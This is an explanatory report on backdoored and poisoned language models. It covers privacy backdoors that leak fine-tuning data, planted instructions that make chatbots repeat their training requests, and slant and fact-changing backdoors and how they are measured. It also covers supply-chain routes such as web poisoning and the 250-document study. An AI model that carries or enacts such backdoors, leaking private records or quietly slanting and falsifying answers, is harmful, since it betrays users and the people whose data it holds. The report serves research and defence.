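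## Can a downloaded model give away the data it is later trained on?

Whoever prepared an open-weight model may have altered it so that they can later recover some of the data it is fine-tuned on. If a hospital downloads such a model and fine-tunes it on patient records to make an assistant for its staff, whoever altered the model could recover some of those records, even though they never left the hospital's computers.

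This attack extracts private text that the model stored in its parameters during training, whereas a backdoor that steals a system prompt or a conversation copies text from the model's current context. The attacker also has to prepare the model before it is trained on the private data.

Researchers call a downloaded model that leaks the data it is later trained on a privacy backdoor. They use the term loosely, since some of these models respond to a secret instruction while others have no typed trigger. The data an attacker can recover depends partly on their access to the fine-tuned model. White-box access lets them read its parameters, while black-box access only lets them send inputs and see the outputs.

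### A neuron that stores a training example

Feng and Tramèr (2024), in *Privacy Backdoors*, altered models so that fine-tuning writes individual training examples into the parameters. Their method starts from a single neuron, one of the small units that make up a model. It receives a list of numbers x and computes:

h = ReLU(wᵀx + b)

The weights w and the bias b are parameters, and ReLU replaces any negative result with zero. The attacker chooses w and b so that only a few inputs give a positive result. On every other input, h is zero and training does not change w or b.

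When an input does activate the neuron, training works out how the model's error L would change with each parameter. These are the gradients:

∇w L = (∂L/∂h) · x

∇b L = ∂L/∂h

Dividing the weights' gradient by the bias's gradient gives x, the input. If x is (0.2, 0.9, 0.5) and ∂L/∂h is 4, the weights' gradient is (0.8, 3.6, 2.0) and the bias's is 4, and dividing gives (0.2, 0.9, 0.5). Training subtracts the same small multiple of each gradient from the parameters. The attacker knows the original parameters, so they can compare them with the final ones and divide the change in the weights by the change in the bias, which also gives x because the multiple cancels out.

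This works only if the neuron changes once. Fine-tuning involves thousands of updates, and later examples would blend with the first. Feng and Tramèr therefore designed the neuron to switch itself off. After it has captured an input x̂, its value for a later input x, before ReLU, is:

(wᵀx + b) − η · (∂L/∂h) · (x̂ᵀx + 1)

Here η is the learning rate, which sets the size of each update. If the subtracted term is large enough, the result is negative for every later input and the neuron never fires again.

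To make that term large, the attacker amplifies the neuron's signal until it overrides the rest of the model. The models in these experiments sorted inputs into C categories, and the amplified signal pushes the captured input into an arbitrary one. That category is wrong with probability 1 − 1/C, and training corrects the mistake by turning the neuron sharply down. If the category is right, training turns the neuron up instead, and it keeps capturing inputs until they form an unreadable mixture. This failure should occur about 2% of the time with 50 categories and 17% with six.

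Capturing text takes one more step. A language model processes a sentence token by token, so independent traps would collect single words from many different sentences. Feng and Tramèr therefore built groups of neurons, one for each position in a sentence, that respond together to the same sentence.

### What the traps recovered

Feng and Tramèr tested the method on BERT-base, an early language model, which they fine-tuned to sort 5,452 short questions by type. From the final parameters they recovered some questions word for word, including "what must a las vegas blackjack dealer do when he reaches 16?" Other reconstructions ended in stray words. One trap captured two questions, one about electricity and one about equity securities, and produced "what discovered equity securities?"

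The published lists contain 16 or 32 reconstructions each, including the failures, so each covers less than 1% of the training questions. So few would be of little use to someone who wanted the whole dataset, but leaking even one medical record can be serious.

The traps also recovered recognisable greyscale photographs from an image model, but the model's accuracy on new photographs was 82.6%, compared with 95.0% for a clean model. Accuracy fell partly because Feng and Tramèr had removed some of the model's layers and features to make room for the traps. They suggest that an attacker could hide the loss of accuracy by starting from a larger model. They report only runs in which the model remained useful, since a trap that fails to close can ruin the whole model.

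These reconstructions required white-box access, which an attacker would have if the owner published the fine-tuned model. With black-box access, Feng and Tramèr recovered an image from a small network in under 10,000 queries, but they had to feed the network arbitrary numbers. A chatbot accepts only text, so this technique doesn't work on one.

These experiments are now old, and they covered only classifiers whose owners fine-tuned all the parameters with the simplest training algorithm. Most developers of language models use Adam, which adjusts each update according to earlier ones, so the simple division no longer works. Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Efficiency to Leakage*, solved this problem by ensuring that each storage neuron changes at most once. They reconstructed 59% to 79% of the training examples from models that included GPT-2, Qwen2 1.5B and Llama 3.2 3B.

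Shi and colleagues studied federated learning, in which several organisations train a shared model on their own computers and send only the parameter changes to a central server. Their attacker runs the server, so they supply the altered parameters and also receive the changes, which someone who only uploads a model would not.

### Was this record in the training data?

In membership inference, an attacker who already has a record tries to find out whether a model was trained on it. If the model was trained only on records of patients with a certain disease, learning that someone's record was included reveals their diagnosis. The attack works because a model usually has a lower error on text it was trained on, but the difference is often too small to be reliable.

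Wen, Marchyok and colleagues (2024), in *Privacy Backdoors*, a different paper with the same main title, found a way to enlarge the difference. Before releasing a language model, the attacker trains it to memorise the records of interest by minimising:

α · (average error on ordinary text) + (1 − α) · (average error on the target records)

The weight α, which was 0.75 in the main experiments, keeps the model useful. During the victim's fine-tuning, the model retains the target records that are in the private data and starts to forget the others. The attacker then measures the model's error on each record.

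The table shows the share of training records that the attack identified when it wrongly flagged 1% of the records not in the training data.

| Records | Clean starting model | Poisoned starting model |
|---|---|---|
| Invented names and contact details | 24.2% | 96.3% |
| Personal details from a public dataset | 4.9% | 87.4% |
| Invented patients with rare diseases | 2.4% | 93.3% |

Suppose an attacker checks 1,000 people from the second row, 100 of whom are in the training data. With a clean model, the attacker would flag about 5 of those 100 and 9 of the other 900, so most of the accusations would be wrong. With the poisoned model, the attacker would flag 87 of the 100 and 9 of the 900, so about nine in ten accusations would be right.

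The first two rows come from GPT-Neo 125M and the third from ClinicalBERT, both small models. Wen and colleagues also raised the success rate on models with up to 2.7 billion parameters. The conditions favoured the attacker, because each personal record appeared ten times in the training data and the attacker could see the model's probabilities as well as its text. When the attacker could see only the five most likely tokens at each step, the rate in the second row fell from 87.4% to 44.8%.

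The owner's fine-tuning method mattered more. The rate fell to 32.6% with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), and to 4.9% when the owner also compressed the model to 4-bit numbers during training. For a clean model trained in the same two ways, the rates were 2.0% and 1.6%.

An attacker doesn't need to choose every record in advance. The attack still identified about 66% of similar records that Wen and colleagues had not used for poisoning. But the attacker must already have a record to test whether it was in the training data, so this method doesn't reveal new text.

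### Getting a chatbot to repeat its training requests

An attacker can also recover unknown text from a chatbot that shows only its replies. Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Be Careful When Fine-tuning On Open-Source LLMs*, planted a secret instruction that makes a model repeat a request from its training data that begins with a word the attacker specifies. The victim then fine-tunes the model on private pairs of requests and responses. The attacker wants the requests, because anyone who has them can get the responses from the finished chatbot.

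Although the model was trained to do this only on the attacker's own data, Zhang and colleagues think it learns to answer the instruction with whatever it predicts a user would write, not just to repeat that data. Fine-tuning on private requests changes those predictions, and therefore the answers.

To check this, the researchers gave the model the instruction and compared the words it wrote after "Please" with the words it had learned to expect from users. The Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two distributions, which is zero when they are identical, was 0.61 for a clean model and 0.11 for the backdoored one.

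Zhang and colleagues tested four Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 models, with 3 to 32 billion parameters, on two sets of 5,000 private examples. An attacker who knew nothing about the data recovered up to 76.3% of the requests word for word. The attacker guessed common first words from public datasets and drew 2,000 outputs for each, or 100,000 outputs for 50 words. In the ideal case, an attacker who knew every first word and how many requests began with it recovered 94.9% from the largest model, but needed about a million outputs.

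These percentages count the requests that turned up somewhere among the outputs. The attacker also gets many false ones and has to tell them apart. Zhang and colleagues scored each output against the training request with the longest matching opening:

match = 2 × (length of the shared opening) / (length of the output + length of the request)

For Qwen2.5 7B, the average match on general requests was 29.8%, compared with 13.4% for a clean model. Genuine requests probably recur more often than invented ones, which helps the attacker tell them apart.

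The attack depends on whether the victim's developer trains the model to predict both the requests and the responses, or only the responses. Zhang and colleagues trained on both, which was the default in the widely used training software they chose. When they trained on responses alone, the average match fell from 29.8% to 5.2%, because training no longer pushed the model to memorise the requests. LoRA made little difference here, although it greatly weakened Wen and colleagues' attack. More passes through the private data made the leak worse.

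### A much weaker result in a later test

Furukawa and Oprea (2026), in *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning*, repeated the planted-instruction attack on four models and two datasets of maths and coding problems. The attack recovered only 0.2% to 4.5% of the training questions, even though near-exact copies counted as successes. In four of the eight model-dataset combinations, a clean model leaked more than the backdoored one.

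Furukawa and Oprea drew only about 40,000 outputs from each model, but this can't be the whole explanation, because Zhang and colleagues recovered 39.6% of the general requests from Qwen2.5 7B with 15,000. The subject matter is another possible cause. Zhang and colleagues report success on maths problems, but the figures in their main maths test are identical to those for their finance data, probably because of a copying error. Their separate maths experiment gave an average match of 50.9%, so maths alone doesn't seem to prevent the attack. Furukawa and Oprea also made three passes through the private data instead of five, which would reduce memorisation. Nobody has tested these differences one at a time, so 76.3% is better read as what the attack can achieve than as what a typical victim would lose.

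Furukawa and Oprea got higher rates without tampering with the downloaded model. In their attack, an outsider contributes about 2% of the fine-tuning data, including examples in which a user asks for a question on some topic and the assistant writes one. This teaches the model to produce questions on demand, including other people's questions from the fine-tuning data. For Qwen2.5 14B on one maths dataset, the share of recovered questions rose from 2.4% to 8.4%. Training only on responses reduced the leak but did not end it. A company that downloads models only from trusted sources can still leak data this way if it trains on material from the public.

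Random strings such as passwords are harder to steal than ordinary sentences. In *Secret Stealing Attacks on Local LLM Fine-Tuning through Supply-Chain Model Code Backdoors* (2026), Li, Zhou and colleagues found that the planted-instruction attack recovered none of the artificial secrets they had scattered through the training data. They recovered more than 98% by tampering with the code that comes with a model, which is a separate problem from a backdoor in the model's parameters.

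### How much protection does differential privacy give?

Differential privacy is a mathematical limit on how much the result of training can depend on any one record. Let D and D′ be two datasets that differ in a single record, M the training procedure, and S any set of possible results. The procedure is differentially private if:

Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

Here δ is a tiny allowance for exceptions, and ε, the privacy budget, sets the strength of the guarantee. With ε = 1, adding someone's record can make a result at most about 2.7 times as likely. With ε = 8, the limit is almost 3,000 times, which sounds like hardly any protection.

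Models are usually trained under such a guarantee with an algorithm called DP-SGD. At each step, it takes a random batch of records, limits the size of each record's gradient, and adds random noise to the total before updating the parameters. The privacy proof covers a worst case in which only one record moves a certain parameter and the attacker sees every update. Real attackers see only the finished model, and an ordinary record's influence is spread over many parameters. Many researchers therefore assumed that the true leak was far below the guaranteed limit, and accepted privacy budgets above 8.

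Feng and Tramèr showed that this assumption fails when an attacker supplies the starting model. They designed a model in which one neuron responds only to a chosen record, and so strongly that nearly all of that record's permitted influence goes into a few known parameters. The noise hides the record's effect in each training step, but the record pushes them in the same direction every time it comes up. After training, the attacker queries the model to check how far those parameters have moved.

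Feng and Tramèr calculated how well this would distinguish a model trained with the record from one trained without it. The table shows their results as the largest factor by which training on the record changes the probability of any outcome.

| Guaranteed ε | Largest factor allowed | Estimated ε with the backdoor | Factor reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7 | 0.64 | 1.9 |
| 3 | 20 | 2.2 | 9 |
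| 5 | 148 | 3.6 | 37 |
| 8 | 2,981 | 5.8 | about 300 |

The backdoor leaks most of what the privacy guarantee allows, but the guarantee still holds, as it does whatever model the training starts from. A budget of 1 still protects the record well, while a budget of 8 could let the attacker be almost certain that the record was in the training data. The calculation applies to a small image classifier with most of its parameters frozen, and to a record the attacker already has. But the same guarantee applies to language models, so their owners have no better reason to assume that the leakage will stay well below the limit.

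Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned a backdoored Llama 3.1 8B on maths problems with DP-SGD, and even a loose privacy budget of 100 cut the average match from 50.9% to 1.3%. Their attack relies on the model's ordinary memorisation, which noise disrupts easily, whereas Feng and Tramèr's backdoor concentrates a record's influence where the noise hides it least. A loose budget that stops the first attack may therefore not stop the second.

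DP-SGD also reduced the share of test problems the model solved from 14.0% to between 1.2% and 4.6%, and training took about one and a half times as much time and memory. A model that has learned so little maths has probably memorised little too, so the test doesn't show whether an owner could have both privacy and a useful model. Li and colleagues found a smaller loss in their experiments, where a privacy budget of 4 stopped the theft of secrets but removed more than half of the benefit of fine-tuning. They also point out that an attacker who supplies the model's code could use it to switch the protection off during training.

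## How is the damage measured, and would readers notice?

Researchers measure each kind of damage differently, so a 90% success rate can mean quite different things in two papers. The measures differ because a stolen password either appears in a model's output or doesn't, while a summary can be partly false or slightly unfair, and two careful people may disagree about it.

| Harm | Usual measure | Main weakness |
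|---|---|---|
| Inserted text | Search for a word or phrase | Ignores how the text uses the words |
| Slanted opinion | A classifier or language model rates the tone | The judge may have a bias of its own |
| Leaked text | Search for an exact copy | Misses a copy with one wrong character |
| Harmful action by an agent | Software reads the tool call | The action may fail or send the wrong data |
| Changed fact | Comparison with the source | Checkers miss many errors |

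### Counting words, copies and tool calls

Keyword search works best when the attacker's text would never occur by accident. In one test by Yan and colleagues, the backdoor was meant to add a fixed, harmless line to Python programs. The clean model never wrote that line, so the attack must explain why it appeared in 39.6% of the backdoored model's programs. A brand name such as McDonald's is harder to interpret, because clean models mention it too.

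Wen and colleagues counted a system prompt as stolen only if the reply copied it exactly. This test rules out lucky guesses, but it counts a reply with one wrong word in a 200-word prompt as a failure, even though the attacker still gets everything of value. Zhang, Rando and colleagues measured the longest common subsequence, which would give the same reply a score of 99.5%.

That measure has the opposite fault, because it counts coincidental matches as leakage. Suppose the system prompt is "Answer politely and never discuss prices" and the model replies "Please answer the survey and never share prices online." Four of the prompt's six words appear in the reply in the right order, so the leakage is 67%, yet the model has revealed nothing. A leakage score therefore means little without a clean model's score for comparison.

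Tool calls have a fixed structure, so software can reliably check which tool the model chose and where it tried to send the data. This check doesn't show whether the application would run the call or whether the data in it is real. Back-Reveal's activation rate and Wen and colleagues' rate for leaked conversations measure different outcomes, so they can't be ranked against each other.

### Who judges the tone?

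Researchers use a classifier or a language model to judge slant, because searching the text can't detect it. Yan and colleagues had ChatGPT rate each answer's sentiment towards the topic from −5 to +5, and counted scores above zero as positive and scores below zero as negative.

The count ignores the strength of the slant. On a question about Joe Biden's position on gun violence, the clean model's answer scored +4 and the answer from the model with a positive backdoor scored +5, which counts as no change. On a question about the foreign policy challenges facing Biden, the answer from the model with a negative backdoor called them "daunting" but scored 0, the same as the clean model's. A drop from +1 to −1 would count in full.

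The judge may also share the bias it is supposed to measure. In this experiment, OpenAI's models wrote the slanted training answers and rated the results, and one of the three topics was OpenAI. If ChatGPT rates praise of OpenAI as neutral, it will count too few positive answers about the company and too many negative ones. Using the same judge for the clean model removes only part of this error, because answers near the boundary between two categories can change category after a tiny change in tone. There is no evidence that ChatGPT favoured OpenAI here, but the design can't rule it out.

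Model spinning used the same classifier to train the model and to score it, which is a more direct form of the problem. An independent judge is better. *A Large-Scale Multi-Dimensional Empirical Study of LLMs for Conversation Summarization* (2026) uses eight judge models, none of which is among the 28 systems it evaluates. But models from different companies learn from much of the same web text and may miss the same things, so it would be worth having people of different political views rate a sample.

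Sentiment has to be scored separately from quality, because a slanted answer can get a higher quality score. Yan and colleagues asked models what data OpenAI trains its models on, and had GPT-4 rate the answers out of 10. The clean model's answer scored 7, the negatively slanted one 8 and the positively slanted one 9. The slanted answers had more content, which apparently raised their scores.

### Why ROUGE misses a wrong number

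ROUGE-2 works like ROUGE-1 but counts shared pairs of neighbouring words instead of single words. Both follow the same formula:

ROUGE-N = (N-word sequences shared with the reference) / (N-word sequences in the reference)

The reference sentence "Floods in the valley killed twelve people and destroyed three hundred homes" has 12 words and 11 pairs of adjacent words. A backdoor that changes "twelve" to "two" alters one of the words and two of the pairs.

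| Summary | Accurate? | ROUGE-1 | ROUGE-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Floods in the valley killed two people and destroyed three hundred homes. | No | 11/12 = 0.92 | 9/11 = 0.82 |
| Flooding in the valley left a dozen dead and ruined 300 homes. | Yes | 5/12 = 0.42 | 2/11 = 0.18 |

The false summary scores more than twice as high as the true one on ROUGE-1 and more than four times as high on ROUGE-2. Some versions of ROUGE ignore word endings, so "Flooding" matches "Floods", but this only raises the true summary's score to 6/12.

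Averaging hides the error further. If the trigger occurs in one article out of 100 and the backdoor changes one word in a 12-word summary, the model's average ROUGE-1 score falls by less than 0.1 points out of 100. Retraining the same model on the same data could easily change the score by more.

Other measures of similarity have the same weakness. *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (2025) warns that high scores on ROUGE, BLEU (a similar measure designed for translation) and BERTScore (which compares meanings rather than words) do not guarantee accuracy. Two sentences that differ only in a number are very similar in meaning by most standards, even though they can't both be true.

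### Checking a summary against its source

A better measure ignores the reference summary and compares the new summary with the article. Many systems do this by testing for entailment, which means asking whether the article's text, if true, makes the summary's statement true as well. *A Large-Scale Multi-Dimensional Empirical Study* first splits the summary into K small facts, a₁ to a_K, and has a language model V compare each one with the source C:

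faithfulness = (number of facts for which V(aₖ, C) = "supported") / K

The false flood summary contains three claims: floods struck the valley, two people died, and the water destroyed 300 homes. If the article gives the death toll as twelve, it supports only two of the three claims, so the summary's faithfulness is 0.67. The paraphrase scores 1, so faithfulness ranks the two summaries correctly, whereas ROUGE ranked the false one higher.

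However, the formula gives every fact equal weight. In a summary with 20 facts, a false death toll lowers the score by only 5%, the same as a misspelled street name. The measure also can't detect slant, since a summary can be faithful and still unfair.

The measurement also depends on whether V's answers are right, and in 2024 they often weren't. *FaithBench* (2024) tested a dozen detectors on summaries by the leading models of the time, and their balanced accuracy ranged from 45% to 58%. Balanced accuracy averages the share of good items accepted and the share of bad items rejected, so guessing gives 50%. The test was deliberately hard, as it used articles on which earlier detectors had disagreed. By May 2025, a judge built on OpenAI's o3-mini had reached 84.0% on the same collection, according to *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* (2025). Its prompt included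 other summaries of the same article in which people had already marked the errors, which a checker of fresh news wouldn't have.

The best general checkers of late 2026 reach about 80% balanced accuracy. In *GauntletScore*, Hobbs and Hinson (2026) tested a system that gives each claim to several models and combines their answers. Over 29,320 claims from eleven datasets, it averaged 79.5%, matching the best single model on the public leaderboard. Hobbs and Hinson founded the company that sells the system, but they have published its answer to every claim, so anyone can recalculate the score.

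The result is weaker than the average on the task closest to detecting a planted error. The dataset for this task consists of full news articles with summaries of several sentences, and contains 501 claims that the article supports and 57 that it doesn't. A checker that approved everything would be right 90% of the time, which is why researchers prefer balanced accuracy. GauntletScore, the best system on the dataset's leaderboard, caught 33 of the 57 unsupported claims, while one of its component models, working alone, caught 21. The additional errors GauntletScore caught were mostly single wrong details in otherwise correct summaries, such as a wrong time or quantity, or two sides swapped. A backdoor that changed one fact per article would produce errors of this kind.

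The system also rejected about 5% of the supported claims. If a publisher ran it on 10,000 claims, ten of which a backdoor had falsified, then at these rates it would catch about six of the ten and wrongly flag about 500 others. An editor would have to check all the flagged claims to find the six.

A rule that compared the numbers in a claim with those in the source caught 29 unsupported claims but wrongly rejected 107 supported ones. Hobbs and Hinson do not say why, but one likely cause is that writers round numbers, add them up and spell them out, as in "a dozen dead".

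These rates are rough because the test included only 57 unsupported claims. The errors were also accidental. An attacker could choose errors that a public checker tends to miss, which would lower the detection rate, but a backdoor that always falsified the same type of detail might be easier to catch.

### What would the clean model have done?

Even a perfectly measured attack success rate is misleading without a clean model's rate for comparison. The clean news classifier, which had four categories, already had an "attack success rate" of 25%.

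Subtracting the clean model's rate helps, but the difference depends on how much room the clean model left. If the clean rate is b and the backdoored rate is a, the share of the remaining outputs that the backdoor converted is:

(a − b) / (1 − b)

This assumes that the backdoor converted no outputs in the opposite direction. Applied to results from Wen and colleagues and from Yan and colleagues, it gives:

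| Target output | Clean model | Backdoored model | Difference in points | Share of the rest converted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| News category "World" | 25% | 96.9% | 71.9 | 96% |
| Positive about Biden | 82.5% | 93% | 10.5 | 60% |
| Positive about OpenAI | 82% | 97% | 15 | 83% |
| Positive about abortion | 35.5% | 73% | 37.5 | 58% |

The Biden backdoor looks almost as strong as the news backdoor when measured by raw success rate, but very weak when measured by the difference in points, which is less than a third of that for the abortion backdoor. The last column shows that the Biden and abortion backdoors converted almost the same share of the answers that weren't already positive. The difference in points is the best guide to how much the public would see, and the share converted is the best guide to how well the model learned.

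Poisoned examples about Biden also give the model extra training on the topic, which alone might change its tone, so a clean model trained on the original data isn't always a sufficient comparison. Yan and colleagues therefore trained another model on the same added requests with unslanted answers. Its rate of negative answers was 0.5% for Biden, 4% for OpenAI and 8.5% for abortion, all within two points of the original model's. The extra training had no real effect, so the slant in the poisoned answers must have caused the change.

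The trigger can also affect a clean model. Even without a backdoor, a summary of an article about a disliked politician may be gloomier than one about an unknown person. The model-spinning experiments controlled for this by inserting the trigger into each article and running both the spun and the original model on it. They also ran the spun model on the unchanged article.

### False activation and contrast topics

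Even a low false activation rate can matter a lot when the trigger is rare. Suppose a backdoor succeeds on 98% of triggered requests and fires on 1% of the others, and one request in 1,000 contains the trigger. In 100,000 requests, the backdoor would fire 98 times because of the trigger and 999 times without it. About nine out of ten cases of misbehaviour would be unrelated to the trigger, so anyone investigating them would struggle to work out what it was. The attacker would also risk discovery about ten extra times for each intended activation.

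When the trigger is a topic, general requests are too easy a test of false activation, as they were for Back-Reveal. Questions about contrast topics (subjects close to the target) are a harder test.

Results on contrast topics are only informative when compared with a clean model's. Yan and colleagues' model with a backdoor about abortion gave negative answers to 32% of questions about abortion and 54.6% of questions about censorship. An auditor who had only this model would probably suspect a backdoor about censorship. But the clean model gave negative answers to only 10% of the questions about abortion and 52.2% of those about censorship.

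Such comparisons also show how much the results vary by chance. On the nine contrast topics for abortion, the share of negative answers changed by between −2.5 and +2.9 points. On the target topic, with 200 questions and a rate near 45%, the margin of error from chance alone is about seven points either way. That is precise enough to detect a rise from 0% to 44.5%, but a tester would need several thousand questions to detect a backdoor that made a model negative three percentage points more often.

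### Does slanted text change minds?

A rise in negative answers matters to the public only if the answers affect readers. Several experiments have tested this with biased AI text. The researchers instructed a model to take a side, which it did in every conversation, and none of the experiments used a backdoor.

Jakesch and colleagues (2023), in *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, asked 1,506 people to write a post on whether social media is good for society. Some wrote alone, and others had a writing assistant that the researchers had set up to suggest continuations arguing for one side. People with a slanted assistant were about twice as likely as those without one to argue its side in their posts. Their stated opinions had also moved toward that side in a survey taken afterwards without the assistant, which suggests that they were not only accepting its sentences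 because that was easier than writing their own. Many had not noticed that the assistant was biased.

In *Biased LLMs Can Influence Political Decision-Making*, Fisher and colleagues (2025) had 299 American Democrats and Republicans talk to a liberal, conservative or neutral chatbot. Participants gave opinions on obscure political topics in one task and divided a city's budget among public services in another. In both tasks, people who talked to a biased chatbot moved towards its side, even when that side opposed their own party's. People who knew more about AI were slightly less affected. People are easier to sway on obscure topics because they have few settled views on them, so the result applies more to a little-known company or local candidate than to a president.

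Opinions of famous candidates move less. Before the 2024 US presidential election, Lin and colleagues (*Nature*, 2025) had 2,306 Americans talk to a chatbot that argued for either Harris or Trump. On a scale from 0 to 100, the pro-Harris chatbot moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her, and the pro-Trump chatbot moved likely Harris voters about 1.5 points towards him. In similar experiments in Canada and Poland, the shifts were around 10 points.

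These figures probably overstate the effect of one backdoored answer, because the chatbots were trying to persuade and could reply to each objection. In a study of almost 77,000 people in the UK, Hackenburg and colleagues (2025) found that a conversation with a model was roughly 40% to 50% more persuasive than a short message written by one. A slanted summary is more like the short message, and persuasion isn't its main purpose. A backdoored model might also slant fewer than half of its answers, as the one with the Biden backdoor did.

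On the other hand, a hidden slant has an advantage over open advocacy because readers don't know to resist it. *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (2026) describes an experiment in which 2,144 Americans each discussed with ChatGPT an economic question on which they disagreed with most economists. Some participants first read that the model was biased, in one version with a photograph of OpenAI's chief executive beside a politician from the opposing party. Believing that the model was biased made people less open to its arguments. Users of a backdoored model would get no such warning. General suspicion isn't a good remedy either, since in this experiment it made people less likely to give up misconceptions when the model gave them the mainstream view of economists.

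How far a backdoor would move opinion in practice is still unknown. A small shift would matter most if it reached many people over a long time, and experiments with a single conversation can't measure that.

### Would anyone notice the errors?

Yan and colleagues read some of their backdoored model's answers and found the bias hard to identify without consulting other sources. They knew what to look for, so an ordinary reader would presumably do worse. A false number in a summary is also hard to notice, because "killed two people" reads as naturally as "killed twelve people", and a reader would have to check the original article to catch the error.

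In the Reuters Institute's 2026 survey, only 42% of people who use chatbots for news said they always or often click through to the original sources, according to Press Gazette's *News publishing trends for 2026*. The share ranged from 26% in Denmark to 56% in South Korea. The Decoder's *More people get news from AI chatbots but trust remains low* gives the figure as 4% of all respondents, which is lower mainly because only about one in ten used chatbots for news.

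Among chatbot users who clicked through, 44% said they did so to verify facts. If the same share holds for people who click often, about 18% of those who get news from chatbots regularly check that news. The true figure may be lower, because people tend to exaggerate their good habits in surveys.

Professional duty doesn't guarantee a check either. Hobbs and Hinson cite a public database that listed 2,292 court cases with invented or suspect AI content by November 2026. In one case, a law firm's AI tool produced nine citations, eight of them fictitious, and the lawyers filed them. The database can include only errors that someone eventually found, and it leaves out lawyers who checked in time. Still, a citation to a nonexistent case is much easier to disprove than a slightly wrong number.

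A reader who does find an error has little reason to suspect an attack, because ordinary errors are common. In a study by the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters, and the BBC, journalists from 18 countries assessed more than 3,000 answers that ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity gave to questions about the news. *Largest study of its kind shows AI assistants misrepresent news content* (EBU, 2025) reports that 45% of the answers had at least one significant problem, 31% had serious problems with their sources, and 20% had major inaccuracies, including invented details and outdated information.

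The 45% figure includes missing and misleading attributions, so the 20% figure is a better guide to how often the content itself was badly wrong. Gemini raised the average, with significant problems in 76% of its answers. If each assistant supplied a quarter of the answers, the other three averaged about 35%. All four products have changed a good deal since October 2025.

More recent tests had mixed results. In summer 2026, the US broadcaster NPR and NewsGuard, a company that rates news sources, asked chatbots about false stories spread by China, Iran and Russia. *AI chatbots may be better than search engines* (Huo, 2026) reports that the chatbots mostly debunked the stories, but the AI summaries above search results did worse. The British fact-checking charity Full Fact asked leading chatbots 22 questions every day for ten weeks. According to its *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, none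 repeated the central falsehoods about sensitive subjects such as asylum support, but they did present outdated figures as current and sometimes described rules for one part of the UK as if they applied everywhere.

A backdoor that made a model repeat a well-known falsehood would therefore be more noticeable now than a few years ago, but an outdated figure or a missing qualification would look like the mistakes that clean models still make.

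Models also add unsupported content to summaries, even though they are given the article. Hobbs and Hinson quote a leaderboard from October 2026 on which the newest models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI did this in between 6.5% and 19.2% of their summaries. GPT-4.1, from April 2025, did so in only 5.6%, so newer models have not eliminated the problem.

Suppose a model makes accidental errors in 10% of its summaries, and a backdoor makes it falsify every summary that mentions a certain company. If one summary in 1,000 mentions the company, then 10,000 summaries would include about 1,000 with accidental errors and ten with planted ones. A reader who found a false statement and assumed it was an accident would be right about 99% of the time. But the company's press officer, who reads only the ten summaries that mention it, would find a false statement in every one.

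## How could such a backdoor reach users, and has it happened?

A backdoor can harm people only once they use a model that contains it. A company that slants its own model has no trouble arranging that, but an outside attacker has to get the backdoor into a model that someone else trains, downloads or stores. The main routes differ in the access they require and in who might catch the attack. (A model's "weights" are its parameters.)

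| Route | What the attacker needs | Who could notice |
|---|---|---|
| Web text collected for pre-training | A place to post text where developers' crawlers will find it | Site moderators, and developers who filter the text |
| A shared fine-tuning dataset | A chance to contribute examples, or a free dataset that others choose to use | People who maintain or review the dataset |
| A republished open-weight model | An account on a model-sharing site | The original developer, or a user who compares the copy with the original |
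| Direct editing of stored weights | Permission to overwrite the model file | Anyone who has an untouched copy |

### Planting text on the web

Web text is the easiest route for an attacker, because developers collect much of their pre-training data from public sites. Souly and colleagues cite an estimate that an attacker could manipulate up to 6.5% of the text taken from Wikipedia, or about 0.27% of Dolma, a pre-training dataset. Most pre-training text comes from other sites, though. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) showed that attackers can also add text to other people's sites through public discussion pages.

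A planted text may never reach a model's training data, because the crawler may miss the page and developers filter what they collect. Graf and colleagues developed HalfLife, a method for estimating how much planted text gets through. If an attack needs N documents and a share s of the planted ones survives, the attacker has to post N/s. For example, if 1 in 50 survives, an attack that needs 250 documents would take 12,500 posts, which moderators would be much more likely to notice.

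### The 250-document study

The figure of 250 comes from Souly and colleagues' October 2025 paper, a joint project of Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute. They trained 72 models from scratch, each with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion parameters. The standard amount of training text was 20 tokens per parameter, so larger models got more text. Each training set also contained 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents meant to make the model write gibberish after a trigger string.

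To detect gibberish, the researchers measured how unpredictable the output was:

perplexity = exp(−(1/n) · Σ ln pᵢ)

Here n is the number of tokens in the output, and pᵢ is the probability of token i given the text before it. If every token were a random pick from 200 equally likely ones, the perplexity would be 200. Souly and colleagues counted an attack as successful if the trigger raised perplexity by more than 50. The trigger raised it by more than 200 at every model size with 250 poisoned documents, but the attack failed with 100.

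The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, which was 0.0035% of the standard training text for the smallest model but only 0.00016% for the largest. If the share had mattered, the largest model should have been much harder to backdoor. Souly and colleagues point out that larger models can learn from fewer examples, which may make up for the extra clean text.

They found the same pattern when they continued training an existing model with 6.9 billion parameters to add a backdoor that switched its output from English to German. The pattern also appeared when they fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B to comply with harmful requests that included a trigger. It made little difference whether they added 1,000 or 100,000 clean examples.

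However, Souly and colleagues did not train their gibberish-writing models to be assistants, so the study doesn't show whether the backdoor would survive that training. They also say that more complex behaviours may need more poisoned data. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* says the Souly study does not prove that 250 documents could teach one of the most advanced models to steal data.

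### Would 250 documents be enough for a subtle change?

A year later, Hu and colleagues tested a harder behaviour, making an agent run a fixed command, and included the later training stages. Their test with the least poison used 2,500 short documents totalling about 500,000 tokens, roughly as much poisoned text as in Souly and colleagues' 250 longer ones. After clean post-training, the agent issued the command on only 1.4% of triggered prompts, even with 32 attempts at each, whereas a similar amount of poison had reliably produced gibberish in Souly and colleagues' tests. Post-training may have caused part of the difference, and the 1.4% comes from a single training run.

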